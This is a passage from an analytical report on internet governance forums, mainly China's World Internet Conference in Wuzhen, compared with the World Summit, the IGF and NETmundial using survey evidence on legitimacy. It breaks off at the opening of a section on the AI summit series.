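Seven months after NETmundial, the Chinese government launched the annual World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a town in the eastern province of Zhejiang. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the country's internet, hosts it jointly with the provincial government. Anyone can register for the IGF, but the hosts in Wuzhen hand-pick the officials and companies, according to Yang (2024), in *World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty*. Senior Communist Party officials attend every year, and President Xi Jinping has addressed each opening in person, by video or by letter.

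### What Beijing says the conference is for

Most years' themes include the slogan "community with a shared future in cyberspace", though the translation varies. Xi gave it some content at the second meeting, in December 2015, with four principles: respect for cyber sovereignty (the right of each state to govern the internet within its territory), peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order.

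Chinese officials and scholars also argue that the older arrangements leave out the developing world. *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda* (McKune and Ahmed, 2018) summarises their argument that because the United States and Europe built the core of the internet first, control over it stays in rich democracies, although most users now live in developing countries. When the conference became a permanent organisation in 2022, an editorial in the state-run China Daily, *New platform to promote fairer, more wholesome cyberspace* (2022), presented it as a way to help the 2.9 billion people still offline.

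Part of this is true, since few people from the poorest countries attend the IGF. McKune and Ahmed criticize the Chinese government, but they agree that the world needs more internet infrastructure where new users live. They object that many of the states asking for a larger say censor their citizens and prosecute online activists, so a fairer distribution of power between states could leave those citizens worse off.

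*Cyber Sovereignty* (Hulvey, 2022) argues that China also wins support by presenting its reforms as a defence of sovereignty, a right that most governments already cherish. Yang traces Xi's four principles to the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China proposed to its neighbours in the 1950s, and to the 1955 conference of Asian and African states in Bandung. Officials from former colonies may therefore hear a defence of national independence in language that campaigners consider a defence of censorship.

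### The draft declaration of 2014

The organisers had little time to prepare the first meeting, held from 19 to 21 November 2014. *Statement to present at World Internet Conference @ Wuzhen* (Seng, 2014), a participant's message to a mailing list, describes muddled registration and more volunteers than guests. The participant did not blame the hosts, who had organised the event in under 90 days when it would normally take three to six months.

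At about 11 pm on the last night of the 2014 conference, the organisers had a nine-point draft declaration slipped under guests' hotel doors. They wanted any changes by 8 am, and Silicon Republic reported that many guests had already checked out. The organisers of NETmundial in São Paulo had given the public a week to comment, though India had criticised them for haste.

The Register's *Culture CLASH* printed the full text of the draft, which was written in the participants' name and already described the conference as "successfully held". The second point was that states should respect each country's rights to the "development, use and governance of the Internet" and not use superior resources or technology to violate other countries' "Internet sovereignty". The preamble called for a system of "multilateralism, democracy and transparency" but mentioned no role for anyone except governments.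 Other points covered cybercrime, terrorism, trade, child protection and the spread of "positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting content. Under the ninth, participants would have endorsed a "regular cooperation mechanism", in effect the conference itself.

Izumi Aizu, a researcher at Tama University in Tokyo who was active in civil society, sent the organisers a reservation "for the record", which Mueller (2014) passed on to other specialists in *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit*. Aizu thanked the hosts warmly and praised the open dialogue sessions, but wrote that a midnight draft with an 8 am deadline was impossible to deal with and went against the conference's own motto of an internet "shared and governed by all". According to its timestamp, he sent the email about two hours after that deadline. He also objected that the draft left out the multistakeholder approach,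 the Tunis Agenda and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and dwelt too much on economics and technology.

Aizu had also signed a separate community statement that Seng and others drafted before the meeting. Seng presented it in a session on the last morning, and a staff member told him the organisers were pleased to receive it. Guests in Wuzhen could therefore criticise the hosts' position, at least politely and in English.

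The organisers did not adopt the declaration or mention it on the closing day, which spared them a series of public refusals. In *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body*, a 2022 Brookings commentary, the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis recalled that few guests had agreed to sign. He attributed the draft to an unknown source, but it almost certainly came from the organising committee, since guests had to send their changes there. Although the hosts had chosen the guests, the venue and the timetable, they could not get the guests to endorse a text.

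### The Wuzhen Initiative of 2015

The hosts no longer asked for anyone's agreement at the second meeting, held from 16 to 18 December 2015, which ended with a document called the Wuzhen Initiative. According to the translation in DigiChina's *Wuzhen Initiative* (2015), the conference's organising committee put it forward after discussion in a high-level advisory committee, whose members the hosts had invited. The Initiative was closer to a chair's summary than to a joint statement by the attendees. A hasty reader could miss this, because the same paragraph opens by reporting that more than 2,000 representatives from over 120 countries and regions had gathered in Wuzhen.

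The wording was also milder. Sovereignty, which had its own point in 2014, became a clause in the Initiative's paragraph on security, next to the protection of privacy and critical infrastructure. The committee cited the Tunis Agenda, whose absence from the earlier draft Aizu had noted, and the technical bodies' Montevideo statement against surveillance. It wanted companies, civil organisations and technical experts to play a greater part "on the basis of their own functions and responsibilities", which is similar to the Tunis phrase "respective roles". It still wanted a "multilateral, democratic and transparent" system, and did not use the word "multistakeholder" or cite the Universal Declaration.

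Shortly after the meeting, Fadi Chehadé, the ICANN chief executive who had helped launch NETmundial, announced that he would co-chair the advisory committee after leaving ICANN. McKune and Ahmed report that he regarded the committee's 2016 closing statement as a model of a participatory process. That may be a fair description of how the committee worked, but its members had a say because the hosts had picked them, and the other guests had no comparable opportunity.

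### Cyber sovereignty in practice

The conference's own internet access illustrated the principle. At the first four meetings, foreign guests could open websites that the government blocks for everyone else in China. McKune and Ahmed report that the organisers kept Chinese journalists out of the areas where the open connection worked.

In 2015 the organisers refused entry to reporters from *The New York Times*. At that year's meeting, Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, said it would become impossible for any one government to control what people in its territory know. The conference's website published a Chinese version of his remarks in which he instead predicted better machine translation and said governments could usefully analyse people's communications.

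McKune and Ahmed find that, beyond a country's right to pass its own laws, sovereignty in official Chinese usage includes an equal voice in international governance, protection against cyberattacks, and freedom from foreign influence over domestic opinion. Many governments want something like the first two. McKune and Ahmed argue that the third has a weak basis in law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state wrongfully intervenes in another's affairs when it uses coercion over matters the other may decide freely. The Chinese government treats foreign news organisations, companies and activists as sources of interference, though they are not states and mostly only publish or persuade. McKune and Ahmed add that China has spied online on targets abroad, including Chinese exiles, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against interference. A defender of China could cite the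 NSA's bugging of Brazil's president, but that would support applying the rule to both governments.

Bandurski, who writes on the Chinese media, attributed the policy to the Party's fear for its own survival. "If China cannot reshape the internet, the internet will reshape China," he wrote in a ChinaFile discussion after the first meeting. Some Chinese writers say much the same. Ye Zheng, a scholar affiliated with the Chinese military, warned that a country that gives up internet sovereignty loses its ability to guide public opinion and risks unrest.

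In the same discussion, however, Rogier Creemers, a Leiden University scholar who had attended the conference, saw a leadership divided between companies that needed a technically unified internet to expand abroad and officials who wanted less dependence on foreign technology. He also thought that some concerns of governments sceptical of an open internet were legitimate, and that Western governments would have to take them into account.

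Chinese academics have also disagreed widely over what internet sovereignty means and how to apply it, according to a review of the Chinese-language literature by Zeng, Stevens and Chen, cited by Yang. One dispute is over where a network has a border. Since 2019, Chinese research institutes have issued successive versions of a paper on sovereignty at the conference. The first, published on the conference's website (World Internet Conference, 2019), calls cyber sovereignty "a natural extension of national sovereignty" and applies it to equipment, information and people's conduct. The second, in 2020, added obligations, such as not interfering in other countries' internal affairs. The third described sovereignty as an independent legal principle, whatever definition each state prefers. Yang concludes that officials are turning a political slogan into a legal claim. Most of the obligations protect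 other states, so they offer little to a user whose own government has blocked a website.

### Who came

The organisers have never published full lists of participants, and the totals come from them or from Chinese state media.

| Meeting | Participants | Countries and regions | Some of the foreign guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | – | LinkedIn's executive chairman, a Facebook vice-president |
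| 2015 | over 2,000 | over 120 | Russia's prime minister, the founder of Wikipedia |
| 2017 | – | – | Chief executives of Apple and Google |
| 2022 | over 2,100, including online | over 120 | Kaspersky (Russia), Seiko Epson (Japan) |
| 2025 | over 1,600 | over 130 | Invited diplomats from Germany, Japan and Tunisia |
| 2026 | about 1,800 | 138 | Spain's second deputy prime minister, a UN under-secretary-general |

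More countries now take part in the conference, but attendance has not risen. The World Internet Conference (2022) called its 2022 attendance a record, but that total includes online participants. The World Internet Conference (2024) describes the summits in general as drawing more than a thousand representatives from around 80 countries and regions, so the meetings in the table are probably the larger ones. Even the IGF's Lillestrøm meeting had about twice as many people on site as the Wuzhen summit did in 2025 or 2026.

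Foreign leaders were most visible in 2015. McKune and Ahmed count seven heads of state, all from Central and South Asia, and the Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, also attended. Western companies sent their most senior people in 2017. China still had pandemic restrictions during the 2022 conference. Access Partnership's *China's World Internet Conference 2022* (2022) named Kaspersky and Seiko Epson among the foreign firms there and noted a shift from consumer technology to policy.

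Yang compiled an incomplete list of 66 regular government participants from official websites and press reports. Most belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of states that refused to side with either Cold War bloc, and most have joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. Of the listed Belt and Road countries, 23 are among the least developed, and most of those are African. The list also includes Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea. Yang describes a de facto boycott by the main Western countries, above all the United States, but some Western officials have taken part.

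Human rights groups have mostly stayed outside the conference. Before the first meeting, Amnesty International (2014) warned that China wanted to make its domestic internet rules a model for the world. In 2015 Amnesty asked technology companies to boycott the conference, but they attended anyway. Komaitis writes that civil society is "neither invited nor welcome", which is slightly too strong, since Aizu attended the first meeting and described himself as a member of civil society. The conference organisation has since admitted non-profit bodies, including the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance, based in Tanzania (China Daily, 2024). But the hosts choose the members, and a network of parliamentarians is no substitute for a group that campaigns for jailed bloggers.

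### Business, diplomacy and belief

At the first conference's opening ceremony, China's chief internet regulator, Lu Wei, reminded guests that the country had over 600 million internet users. *Top China official urges stronger Internet management* (AFP, 2014) reported his hope that everyone could "find a market here". LinkedIn had launched a Chinese site that year without the group discussions available in English. Facebook, which the government blocked, had reportedly rented offices in Beijing. Both companies had reason to want Lu's goodwill, whatever they thought of his conference. The World Internet Conference (2022) later advertised similar benefits to members: publicity, priority access to important meetings, and contact with government and business.

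Governments had practical reasons to attend as well. McKune and Ahmed note that the countries whose leaders came in 2015 stood to gain from Chinese investment, including in fibre-optic cables. In 2017, while the foreign press wrote about Apple and Google, officials from developing countries discussed infrastructure, poverty and internet access.

Participation by technical bodies is harder to interpret. Low (2025), in *APNIC Response Letter to Invitation from WIC Wuzhen Summit 2025*, accepted an invitation from the minister who runs the Cyberspace Administration. His organisation, APNIC, allocates internet addresses across the Asia-Pacific region. He mentioned its long relationship with the Chinese registry and China's adoption of the newest addressing system, and called the summit a valuable platform for cooperation. APNIC also sits on the conference's advisory council, which is a larger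 commitment than attending to seek business. Still, a regional registry has to work with the Chinese authorities wherever they hold their meetings, and Low's letter does not suggest that the conference should make rules.

Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia, are the governments most likely to accept the principle of cyber sovereignty, and Yang finds that they have attended the conference most consistently. But several of them had already proposed an international code of conduct along these lines at the UN in 2011, three years before the first conference. Even Medvedev, who shared the hosts' aim of equal rights in internet management, wanted that work done within the UN, drawing on the ITU, rather than through the conference when he spoke in Wuzhen in 2015.

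Yang suggests that the conference is affecting global rule-making. She cites a 2018 UN General Assembly vote that set up a working group on how states should behave online. Of the 119 countries that voted in favour, 52 were frequent guests at the conference. But about 62% of all UN members voted for the resolution, compared with at most 79% of the regular guests, if all 66 on her list are counted. Many of these guests would probably have voted for it without attending, because the hosts tend to attract governments that already agree with them. Yang acknowledges that she did not study how other countries received China's message. In separate work on UN cybersecurity negotiations, Hulvey found that liberal and authoritarian states remained polarised.

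### The organisation founded in 2022

On 12 July 2022 the conference became a permanent body based in Beijing. Its six founders were Alibaba, Tencent, the research institute Zhejiang Lab, China's computer emergency response centre, the registry that manages Chinese domain names, and one foreign organisation, the mobile industry association GSMA. Li's *South China Morning Post* article, *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'*, reported that the founding members came from nearly 20 countries but that the body had not published a list of them. By June 2024 the World Internet Conference (2024) counted nearly 140 members from around 30 countries and regions, and its website later gave 190 from about 40.

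A General Assembly of members is the highest authority, but it meets only once every five years. A Council governs in between, and a Secretariat does the daily work. The organisation's chair is Zhuang Rongwen, the minister in charge of the Cyberspace Administration. China Daily (2023) listed Francis Gurry, a former head of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), as vice-chair. Foreigners therefore hold visible posts, but the chair comes from the Chinese regulator that ran the conference before the organisation took over.

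Members may be companies, institutions, non-profit bodies or individuals, and there is a special category for small firms from developing countries other than China. None of the six categories is for states, so no government other than China's has a seat from which to agree rules. In an article on its website, the World Internet Conference (2022) nonetheless called its founding "a victory for multilateralism in cyberspace" and argued that all countries should agree the rules together, rather than one country setting them alone. The organisation is not multilateral in the usual sense, and the Chinese government's dominant role makes it hard to call multistakeholder.

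The organisation's finances are obscure. Its membership page lists benefits but no fees, and its description of its structure includes no budget. One clue to who pays is that the World Internet Conference (2026) offers return flights, meals and lodging, on application, for a young leaders programme. A ministry and a province originally hosted the annual summit, so public money has probably covered much of the cost.

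Komaitis predicted in 2022 that the new body was unlikely, in the short term, to be recognized as a legitimate place to discuss internet governance or to displace the existing ones. He noted that China itself still relied on ICANN, the engineers' standards bodies and the IGF. He has been right about displacement so far, as governments made the IGF permanent in 2025. He also expected parts of the Chinese approach to spread through exports of surveillance equipment and networks, which do not depend on anyone accepting the conference's authority.

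### Artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 artificial intelligence was one of the summit's five subject areas. WIPO supported that year's meeting, and its director general and the United Nations both sent video messages. The World Internet Conference had also set up an AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program. Its *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab and Yang Yaodong of Peking University, among others. It also lists Zhang Linghan and Jimena Viveros, who had served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, so the programme has some expertise from outside the Chinese government's circle. AI governance was a main theme of a regional summit in Hong Kong in April 2026, which expected about 1,000 participants, according to Digital Watch's *World Internet Conference Asia-Pacific Summit opens in Hong Kong* (2026).

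The theme of the Wuzhen meeting of 3 to 5 November 2026 was open-source AI. Ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries discussed international cooperation on AI, and the conference released an Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) describes 18 proposals under four headings: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit. It lists the Initiative among the summit's released documents and reports no vote or signatures, so the hosts seem to have used the same method as in 2015. China also promotes its views on AI through the separate World AI Cooperation Organization.

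Openness is an easier subject for China than sovereignty was, because Chinese companies have AI models to give away. *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision of open, inclusive AI* (Xinhua, 2026) describes Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda who built an advice service for farmers on Alibaba's freely available model Qwen. He chose it because it was cheaper, easier to adapt and better at Ugandan languages. Xinhua is the state news agency and naturally picked a success, but those are good reasons to use a model. They have no bearing on who should govern AI, and a developer can download Qwen without having any opinion of the conference.

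At the opening, Spain's second deputy prime minister, Yolanda Díaz, said that the summit "showcases a way of common governance". This was unusually warm praise from a member of an EU government, though she spoke as a guest and then talked mainly about fair access to AI. Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, whose department houses the IGF's secretariat, asked the audience to turn openness from a principle into practice.

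## What the four internet forums show when compared

All four forums drew people from about a hundred countries or more, although they differed in almost every feature of their design.

| | World Summit, 2003–2005 | Internet Governance Forum (IGF), since 2006 | NETmundial, 2014 | World Internet Conference, since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rule | Every UN member state; other bodies needed accreditation, which governments could refuse | Open registration | Registration, with a limit on each country's officials | Hosts invite the guests; since 2022 they also admit members to a standing organisation |
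| Agenda control | A preparatory committee of all member states | An advisory group that the UN Secretary-General appoints; participants propose many of the sessions | Brazil's internet steering committee and the technical organisations | China's internet regulator and a provincial government |
| Role of non-state participants | Observers without a vote | Speakers and organisers on a similar footing to governments | Equal speaking time and seats on the drafting committees | Speakers, advisers and members whom the hosts choose |
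| Output | Non-binding texts that governments negotiated | Session reports and organisers' summaries | A non-binding statement that the meeting adopted by acclamation | Texts that the organisers issue |
| Breadth of attendance | 175 countries in Geneva, 174 in Tunis | 178 countries in Kyoto in 2023 | 97 countries | 138 countries and regions in 2026, by the hosts' count |
| Recorded dissent | Civil society's rival declaration in 2003; many states' objections at the 2025 review | No text to object to | Russia, Cuba, India and several civil society groups | Few guests would sign the 2014 draft, and one sent a written reservation |
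| Survival | Ended in 2005; UN reviews in 2015 and 2025, with another due in 2035 | Annual; permanent since December 2025 | One meeting and a follow-up in 2024; the Initiative wound down in 2016 | Annual; a permanent organisation since 2022 |

Comparing one forum with another proves little because too much differs between them. NETmundial and the first Wuzhen conference took place in the same year, but they had different hosts, guests, rules and purposes, and nobody can tell which difference mattered. Four narrower comparisons hold more constant: early and late drafts of the same World Summit texts, the IGF in Riyadh and in Lillestrøm, NETmundial and the Initiative named after it, and the Wuzhen conference in 2014 and after 2022.

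The clearest pattern in the table is that the two forums that still meet every year are the two that do not ask participants to adopt anything. This pattern needs care because the other two did not end through failure. Governments planned the World Summit as two meetings, and Brazil planned NETmundial as one.

### Membership

The government share of IGF participants fell by 21 percentage points between the Riyadh meeting and the Lillestrøm meeting six months later, according to the organisers' own comparison. Open registration cannot explain the drop, because the rule was the same at both meetings. The host, travel costs and timing may each have played a part.

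The comparison does not establish that Riyadh's tilt towards governments changed anyone's opinion of the forum. A year later, governments made the IGF permanent, and no speaker at the adoption objected. One lopsided meeting seems to have done little harm, although the governments that made the decision were the group it had favoured.

Restrictive rules did not keep people away either. In September 2005 China's motion ended the attempt to accredit Human Rights in China, and two months later the Tunis summit drew thousands more people than the Geneva summit had. The Wuzhen hosts choose their guests, yet the number of countries they report attending has risen. But because of the restrictions, the forums lost the confidence of particular groups, chiefly human rights organisations, which saw their exclusion as a reason to doubt the outcome too.

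### Agenda control

The World Summit's convenors could not keep a dispute out, because any government could raise a subject and those that cared most about one shaped the agenda. Dany traces the inclusion of internet governance partly to an ITU conference in Marrakesh, held while the summit's regional conferences were under way. ITU member states argued there about what role the ITU should have in running the internet, and they carried the argument into the summit's preparations.

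The organisers of NETmundial fixed two agenda items in advance, chose the committees and had a finished statement after two days. But their control had limits, since the host could not get net neutrality into the text over companies' objections.

A convenor with full control of the agenda can publish whatever it likes, but only in its own name. In 2014 the Wuzhen hosts controlled the guest list and the draft, but their guests refused to sign. Since 2015 the organising committee has issued its texts on its own authority. It made this change seven years before the permanent organisation was founded, so the organisation cannot be the reason that no such refusal has happened since. Much else had also changed by the 2020s, including the main subject and which foreign companies came. The organisation brought in members from about 40 countries, a modest gain for a conference that already claimed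 guests from more than 120.

### The role of non-state participants

Dany's comparison of the 15 successive versions of the Geneva texts is the clearest test of whether access to the process produces influence, because the governments, the campaigners and the subject stayed much the same from February to December 2003. Campaigners' proposals lost ground in the second half of the year, while their access to the negotiating rooms was, on the whole, widening. If access produced influence, their proposals should have gained ground.

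The approaching deadline and governments' hardening positions help explain the losses. In the German-language article *Ambivalenzen der Partizipation*, Dany goes further and argues that the new arrangements for participation hindered the influence of NGOs.

One Country's *Civil Society innovates for influence at WSIS* reports a more favorable count, which attributed about 60 percent of the final documents' language or ideas to civil society. Both accounts may be accurate, since Dany studied three of the most contested issues, while a long UN declaration contains many passages that nobody disputes.

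The summit's 2025 review complicates the pattern, because one late change favoured campaigners. According to International IDEA, civil society groups criticised the first full draft for its lack of tangible accountability mechanisms. Governments later added a reference to the São Paulo guidelines on good multistakeholder practice, but the wording did not commit them to anything. As a deadline approaches, proposals that would bind or divide governments seem to be more at risk than campaigners' proposals in general.

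Campaigners' reactions also depended on what the convenor had promised them. *Through the looking glass* describes how talk of "full" participation at the World Summit raised hopes that the ITU and powerful states could not or would not meet, which left many civil society participants feeling betrayed after Geneva. The IGF promises a discussion and holds one every year, so although campaigners complain that it achieves too little, they have no comparable reason to feel deceived.

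NETmundial gave non-state participants as much speaking time as governments. Civil society speakers disliked parts of the text but told the hosts they would keep working with them, while Cuba and Russia wanted internet governance left to the UN system. A convenor that offers companies and campaigners an equal role will therefore gain the confidence of some groups and lose that of others.

### The kind of output

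NETmundial and the NETmundial Initiative date from the same year and shared a name, principles and two backers, ICANN and Brazil's internet steering committee. The audience in São Paulo cheered NETmundial's statement in April, but the Internet Society declined to join the Initiative in November. Its refusal is more significant than the Just Net Coalition's, because the Internet Society's chief executive had sat on a committee for the April meeting, while the Just Net Coalition had rejected the results of both.

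The founders, the intended lifespan and the participants' chance to edit a text all changed between the April meeting and the later institution, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered most. But neither organisation gave the São Paulo principles as its reason for refusing. The meeting's backers could not transfer its goodwill to an institution.

Asking participants to accept a text also reveals disagreement. The World Summit and NETmundial did this, and their objectors left a record of who disagreed and why. Nobody has to agree to an IGF summary or a Wuzhen initiative, so the lack of formal objections to them is not evidence of consent.

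Negotiated texts can also last. In 2025 governments repeated the definition of internet governance that they had agreed twenty years earlier. But lasting influence was hard to predict. In 2007 GISWatch's *WSIS* said that the summit's impact on all parties seemed to be receding only sixteen months after it ended. The bargain over ICANN and the IGF, which governments had fought over hardest, became the summit's most durable result, perhaps because no side could get a better one.

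### Drawing people in and getting results accepted

Attendance at a forum and acceptance of its outcome had different causes. Thousands of campaigners came to Geneva in 2003 and issued a rival declaration. Guests travelled to Wuzhen in 2014 and then declined to sign its declaration. NETmundial had the narrowest attendance of the four, yet only three of the governments present objected to its statement, and most non-government participants applauded it.

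Convenors can provide much of what attracts participants, but those who withheld their acceptance tended to object to how the final text reached them. Latin American groups in 2003, India in São Paulo, a guest in Wuzhen, and several governments at the 2025 review all complained that the last stage was rushed or secretive. The shared complaint is striking because these parties agree on very little.

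Complaints about the timetable are still weaker evidence than they look, because a delegation that dislikes a text can blame the timetable and give less offence than by attacking the content. India also joined the consensus in 2025 despite its complaint. More time would have removed one honest reason for refusing and one excuse, but it would not have changed Russia's position on sovereignty.

### Could something other than design explain the results?

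The convenor's power and money explain attendance well but endorsement badly. China offers access to a huge market and pays for some of its visitors, and Saudi Arabia could probably fill places in Riyadh with its own officials. But one of the richest of the four hosts met the plainest refusal, while Brazil, with much less to offer, won the broadest approval for a jointly written text. Power did affect what the texts contained. The United States convened none of these forums, but at Tunis it kept its authority over the internet's root zone, and in São Paulo it had wording on mass surveillance removed.

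The World Summit and the IGF had a UN mandate, and both drew more countries than the other two forums. But the UN admits nearly every state, so these cases cannot separate the effect of its authority from the effect of its membership. A mandate also brings procedures for review and renewal that can keep a subject under discussion for decades. Some of what looks like the World Summit's own design is older UN practice. Böhling (2010), in *Transnational institution-building in the United Nations*, argues that the summit's approach to participation was the cumulative effect of three or four decades in which non-state groups had worked their way into UN conferences. The mandate did not prevent disputes over the results. Civil society rejected the Geneva texts, and in 2025 the United States dissociated itself from parts of a UN outcome that others had wanted to be stronger.

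Urgency helped to bring people together for NETmundial in 2014, but how they were to be organised still mattered. The meeting would hardly have happened without Edward Snowden's disclosures, which probably also made participants readier to compromise. The follow-up meeting in 2024 had no comparable shock behind it and attracted about half as many people. But the NETmundial Initiative failed even though it began within months of the 2014 meeting, while the scandal was still fresh, and the World Summit and the IGF drew large numbers without a crisis.

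**Low stakes that made attendance easy.** Rivals such as the United States and China both send many people to the IGF, where neither risks much. Taking part can still be hard for small states. Digital Watch's *Legitimacy of multistakeholderism in IG spaces*, a record of a session at the 2023 IGF, reports that a representative of one such state asked for stronger existing forums because her country cannot follow discussions in many places. High stakes can also raise attendance. More people went to Tunis, where control of ICANN was in play, than to Geneva, although the number of countries hardly changed. Governments attend when they risk little by going, and also when they might lose a lot by staying away. Their acceptance is more informative in the second case, because they have something to lose. Even a non-binding text carries some risk, since India needed to consult before accepting the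 one in São Paulo.

### What the surveys add

Surveys measure people's beliefs more directly than their travel does. In 2018 and 2019 Jongen and Scholte interviewed 529 people who were active in internet governance. The sample consisted of all 30 people who had sat on ICANN's board since 2015, 132 of its staff, 305 outside participants who work on its policies (its "community"), and 62 regular IGF participants who took no part in ICANN. Respondents rated their confidence in the current workings of several bodies from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

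| Average confidence, 0 to 4 | ICANN insiders | Regular IGF participants outside ICANN |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| IGF | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Own national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| ITU | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Each group had more confidence in the body it attended than the other group did. Within ICANN, average confidence also fell with distance from the centre, from 3.11 among staff and 3.00 on the board to 2.45 in the community. In a parallel survey of 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations, ICANN averaged 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 3, and about half of the leaders gave no opinion. People may learn to trust an institution by working in it, or work in it because they already trust it, and a single round of interviews cannot distinguish the two.

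Jongen and Scholte find that confidence was lowest in the bodies where governments have the largest role, and conclude that their respondents preferred multistakeholder arrangements. That describes the respondents fairly, but they had chosen to take part in such arrangements, and 28% felt they knew too little about the ITU to judge it. Officials from G77 telecommunications ministries might well rank the same bodies differently.

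Funding participation may raise participants' confidence in a forum without raising it much among outsiders. ICANN had paid for years to bring in people from under-represented regions, and its participants from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa were at least as confident in it as Europeans were. In the parallel survey, leaders in the Philippines and South Africa whom ICANN had not courted gave it the lowest scores, 1.27 and 1.29 out of 3.

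The most surprising result is that most of the 467 insiders did not connect inequalities of influence at ICANN with their confidence in it, even when they belonged to the disadvantaged group. Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, used the insiders' answers to test whether people who saw unequal influence trusted ICANN less. They asked about age, gender, race, command of English, and the gap between the Global North and South. Only about one respondent in twenty saw no North–South gap, and about one in fourteen saw none in language. When interviewers asked respondents an open question about the reasons for their confidence, only 20 mentioned any of these inequalities.

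The North–South gap was the exception. For each step up a four-point scale of how large respondents thought the gap was, the odds of greater confidence fell by 37%. Governments of developing countries also complain about this inequality more than any other in internet forums, so the general result does not justify convenors ignoring it. Satisfaction with ICANN's accountability had the strongest link with confidence, and each step up in satisfaction multiplied the odds of greater confidence by about 3.6. People who felt that they benefited personally were also more confident, which is relevant to forums that offer their guests business or prestige.

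*Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* draws on the same interviews and ties confidence in ICANN to many of its institutional features. Respondents rated transparent decisions as more important (3.86 out of 4) than giving every stakeholder a chance to take part (3.67). The gap is small, but it fits the complaints about how final texts reached delegates in São Paulo, Wuzhen and New York.

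These are associations, and people who trust ICANN may rate its accountability generously because they trust it. Experiments handle this problem better. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an online survey experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read one sentence about an international organisation, for instance that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything. Participants were randomly assigned, so a difference between the groups probably came from the sentence.

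All six kinds of sentence raised confidence when Dellmuth and colleagues pooled the results. Claims that an organisation strengthened democracy raised it most, by 0.53 points, followed by claims about prompt action (0.46) and open meetings (0.43). The claim that all countries had an equal say raised it least, by 0.26. Supporters of government-run bodies rely heavily on the argument that states are equal, but it did not persuade these citizens much. The delegates whom a forum has to persuade may respond differently.

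The effects differed by subject. Five of the six sentences raised confidence in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by a statistically significant amount, two did so for the UN's work on security, and none did for its work on climate change. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that people demand more of organisations with more power over them, and the UN's climate body has little. If so, better procedure might do least for the reputation of a forum that decides nothing, such as the IGF. The evidence for this is thin, because the climate effects may be smaller rather than absent. All six were positive, and the largest, 0.29 points for prompt action, only just missed significance.

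None of this transfers directly to forums that states convene. ICANN runs a service the internet needs every day, so its participants can judge it by whether names and addresses work, while a summit has no such service. The 467 insiders were regulars who had attended at least three of nine recent meetings. Jongen and Scholte acknowledge that their sample omits people who could not afford to come and people who left in frustration. Of those surveyed, 120 were white men over 40 from the Global North with advanced English, and only five people were on the disadvantaged side of all five divisions. High confidence among those who stay can coexist with the exclusion of others. The Internet Engineering Task Force has the best scores in the table, yet Corinne Cath, whose research Digital Watch summarises, found through observation and interviews that its procedures are formally open but its culture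 shuts out minority voices.

Surveys of individuals also don't measure how governments behave. An official may admire a forum but vote against its text on their government's instructions. Government participants at ICANN were about as confident in it as anyone else, although their states have only an advisory role there. Among Russian leaders who had an opinion of ICANN, confidence was close to the American level, even though their government had spent years attacking the organization.

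### Findings

1. Open registration does not produce a balanced meeting by itself. The support is strong, because the IGF's mix changed sharply between two hosts under the same rule.

2. A large and varied attendance is poor evidence that people accept a forum's results. The support is strong, with clear examples in Geneva in 2003 and Wuzhen in 2014.

3. Access to the negotiations does not guarantee influence over the final text. The support is strong for contested issues in the Geneva phase of the World Summit and moderate elsewhere.

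4. A convenor can avoid public refusal by issuing texts in its own name, but such texts commit nobody else. The support is strong for the first part, which the Wuzhen hosts' change of method illustrates, and follows from the nature of the text for the second.

5. People accept a text more readily when they have had a chance to change it and time to consult others. The support is moderate, since the complaints recur across forums but some may be excuses.

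6. A convenor cannot count on transferring the goodwill of a successful meeting to a permanent body. The support is moderate, because it rests on the NETmundial Initiative alone and several things changed at once.

7. A UN mandate widens attendance and helps a process to last. The support is moderate, and the cases cannot separate the mandate from the UN's nearly universal membership.

8. Unequal influence does little to reduce confidence among regular participants, except where they see a gap between North and South. The support is moderate for ICANN and weak for forums that states convene.

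## The AI summit series from Bletchley Park to Geneva

A government volunteers to host each AI summit and the others accept, as no treaty or UN resolution created the series. The host then chooses the guests and the theme and leads the drafting of the final text. Switzerland announced in the Federal Council's press release *AI Summit 2027* (28 January 2026) that it had prepared a bid with India, the host at the time, and that the final decision would come at India's summit in February. This process is closer to NETmundial, which Brazil called on its own initiative, than to the World Summit, whose rules every UN member could help to write. But NETmundial let companies and campaigners edit its statement, whereas only governments and international organisations adopt the main text of an AI summit.

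### Bletchley Park, 2023

The British government held the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had suggested that Britain convene talks on the ethical use of AI, starting with a global summit in London by the end of 2019 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Convening was one of the few ways Britain could exert influence because, as the paper points out, it lacked America's hold over the AI industry, the European Union's power over its market and China's economic weight.

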